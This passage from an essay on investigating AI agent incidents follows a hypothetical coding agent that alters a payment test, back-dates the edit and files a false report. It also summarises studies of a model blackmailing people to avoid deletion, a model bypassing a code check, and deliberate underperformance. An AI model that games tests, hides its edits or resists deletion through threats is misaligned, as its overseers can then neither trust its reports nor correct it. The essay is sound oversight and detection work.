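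**Investigators should search with suitable tools.** In the example, they can find the altered value by comparing the tests with the backup. An older copy of the history on a colleague's computer shows that the edit isn't really months old. If the project is large, investigators can give each group of files to a separate AI session, which greatly helped the coding agents described earlier.

### Finding the cause without accusing too soon

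The investigators now know that the agent altered a test, but not why. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* distinguishes misalignment, in which a model knowingly goes against the user's wishes, from a mistake, in which it causes harm without realising. The distinction matters for the repair because a simple block on editing tests may stop a confused agent, while one that means to deceive might look for a way around it.

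The post lists ten cases in which alarming behaviour had a more innocent explanation. In one, Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people in 86% of runs when it faced deletion. This fell to 18% when researchers removed an instruction to consider how its situation affected its ability to pursue its goals. So the instruction explains much of the blackmail, but 18% is still a high rate. The ten cases don't show how often alarming behaviour has a more innocent explanation, because they were chosen as examples of it.

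UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* describes a related criticism, that researchers find such behaviour by deliberately looking for it, so they can't say how common it is in ordinary use. Anthropic gives a similar warning about its own automated searches for failures. An investigator who finds one altered test after a long search shouldn't report that the agent "routinely" alters tests.

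Experiments can help separate the possible causes. The forum post describes one in which the model Kimi K2 Thinking had to submit a small change to a program, but hundreds of existing errors might block the change.

The model could either fix all the errors or break its instructions by getting around the check. It got around the check in 13% of runs. Its written reasoning included remarks that fixing the errors would be a lot of work.

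The researchers tested whether this was laziness by reducing the number of errors, and the model then got around the check less often. They asked it what someone else in that position should do, and it never advised leaving the errors alone, so it didn't seem to have misunderstood the task. They also let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. A model that was hiding something should have chosen a narrower review after cheating, but this model didn't. They concluded that the laziness was real and that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment, though they acknowledged that the model might have recognised the test or found it confusing.

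*Model Incrimination* applies a similar method in six simulated settings. It begins with a list of possible explanations. Anthropic has automated part of the work with a system that edits a model's instructions and measures whether the model's behaviour changes. The system also writes an explanation for each case. These explanations are often compelling, but Anthropic doesn't treat them as established.

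Investigators can also clear a model too soon if they stop at an innocent explanation. A forum post, *Why did my model do that*, argued that confusion about the user's wishes explained nearly all the deliberate underperformance of two models, R1 and o3, in one test. A commenter strongly disagreed about o3, citing more detailed experiments in which its behaviour also depended on the consequences.

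An incident may have several causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* covers causes in the system (such as training), in the context (such as a faulty tool) and in the agent's own errors of understanding or judgement. Finding a badly worded instruction doesn't rule out a training problem that made the agent respond to it badly.

In the payment case, suppose the investigators repeat the task 40 times from the saved files, and the agent alters the test in 12 runs. They then add a sentence telling the agent that it may leave the bug unfixed as long as it reports this, and it alters the test in one of 40 runs. The demand that every test pass therefore seems to be a large part of the cause.

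The false date might still have an innocent explanation. Programmers sometimes tidy a project's history by folding a small edit into an older entry, and the software may keep the older date. If the agent were only tidying, it should do this about as often in runs where it had nothing to hide as in runs where it did. The investigators find that it did so in nine of the 12 runs with an altered test and in one of the other 28. This makes concealment much more likely, though it doesn't establish why the agent did it.

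### A second team and a complete summary

Next, the company gives the saved files to a second team without mentioning the flag or the first team's findings. *Pilot study about the incidence of missed injuries* (Chacón Alves, Marín Mateos and colleagues, 2015) describes a similar practice in a Spanish trauma unit, where the doctors who carry out the tertiary survey haven't taken part in the patient's initial care.

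The letter searches and the audits of sabotaged research described earlier both support a second look. Neither tested hiding the first finding from a second team, so the benefit of doing that is an inference.

Hiding the first team's findings from the second team can slow the investigation, because a good lead can save a lot of time. The second team should therefore write down its own findings first, then compare them with the first team's. The company could also mix the suspicious run with a few ordinary ones. If the second team reports serious misconduct in the ordinary runs too, it may be too ready to see misconduct.

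Suppose the second team finds the same three components and also notices that the agent repaired the company's refunds program earlier that day. One of that program's tests had kept failing, then began to pass after an unusually small edit. The agent may have fixed the fault or altered another test.

The draft summary leaves this out because its title is "Payment program incident". Anthropic's automated audit lost correct flags at the same stage. The company should therefore go through every flag in both teams' notes and check that the summary explains it, dismisses it with a reason or lists it as unresolved. This check puts the refunds test back on the list.

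### When another search is worth the cost

Investigators could always search for one more thing, so they need a rule for stopping. A simple one is to search again while

chance that something remains × chance that the search would find it × loss avoided > cost of the search

The investigators put the chance that a refunds test was altered at 40%. They have an AI model compare every refunds test with the company's written rules, which would find an altered test, if there is one, 60% of the time. The search finds nothing, which lowers the chance to 21%, by the calculation in the previous section. If finding an altered test would avoid a loss of $100,000, another search with the same 60% detection rate is worth up to 0.21 × 0.60 × $100,000, or $12,600.

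| Searches that found nothing | Chance that an altered test remains | Most that another search is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | $24,000 |
| 1 | 21% | $12,600 |
| 2 | 9.6% | $5,800 |
| 3 | 4.1% | $2,500 |
| 4 | 1.7% | $1,000 |

An accountant can recalculate the expected refunds by hand for $4,000, so the company pays for this second search, which also finds nothing. A third search, using old bank records, would cost $9,000 but is worth only $5,800, so the company stops. There is still about a one in ten chance that it has missed an altered test.

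The table assumes that each new search would find 60% of the altered tests that all earlier searches missed. If the accountant tended to miss some of the same kinds of altered tests as the AI model, and so would find only 30% of those the model missed, the second search would be worth $6,300. Repeating a search that always misses the same tests would be worth nothing, even with a 21% chance that something was wrong. The company should then find a different method or limit the damage.

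Limiting the damage also reduces the value of searching. If a person approves every large refund, the possible loss might fall to $30,000, and the second search would be worth about $3,800, slightly less than it costs. Such limits help when the stakes are very high, because even an unlikely problem can then be worth searching for. If the possible loss is $1 billion, a search with a 10% chance of finding a problem that has a 0.1% chance of existing is worth $100,000. A company that can't reduce such a loss may have good reason to keep searching for a long time.

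These figures are guesses, but investigators can check whether the decision depends on them. With the other numbers unchanged, the second search would be worth $6,000 if the chance of an altered test were 10% and $21,000 if it were 35%, both more than $4,000. The most tempting mistake is to count only the company's own losses and leave out losses to customers and the harm other copies of the agent could do if the company never learned what this one had done.

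### The closing statement

NIST recommends that organisations use set criteria to declare a recovery over, and that they write a report on what happened. In an AI investigation, the company should choose its criteria before it knows the result, so that investigators can't close the case just because everything seems to fit together. It might require that every component on its list has an answer, that a second team has reported its findings, and that no further search is worth the effort.

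The company's closing statement could look like this:

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Found | An altered payment test, a misleading date in the change history and a false closing report |
| Cause | Pressure to pass every test contributed; the agent probably also tried to hide the edit |
| Searched | The payment program's files, history and command log; the refunds tests, by two methods |
| Not searched | Other agents with the same instructions; actions that the command log didn't capture |
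| Remaining doubt | About a 10% chance of an altered refunds test |
| Action taken | New instructions; manual approval of large refunds |
| Reopen if | A customer reports a wrong refund, another agent alters a test, or someone finds missing log entries |

An outsider reading this might object that the company should check the other agents before closing the case, since the same instructions could have led them to alter tests too. That objection seems right, and the outsider could raise it only because the company had listed what it didn't search.

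Companies may have good reasons to withhold some details, because a published list of blind spots could help attackers, and future models might learn from it which kinds of misconduct are hard to detect. A company could give the full statement to an outside evaluator and publish a shorter one that describes what it left out. Anthropic says it is setting up a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour.

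Someone also needs to watch for the conditions that would reopen the case. If refund complaints go to a department that doesn't know about the investigation, a wrong refund won't lead anyone to reopen it. The company should name a person to receive those complaints, and keep the saved files for as long as the case could reopen.
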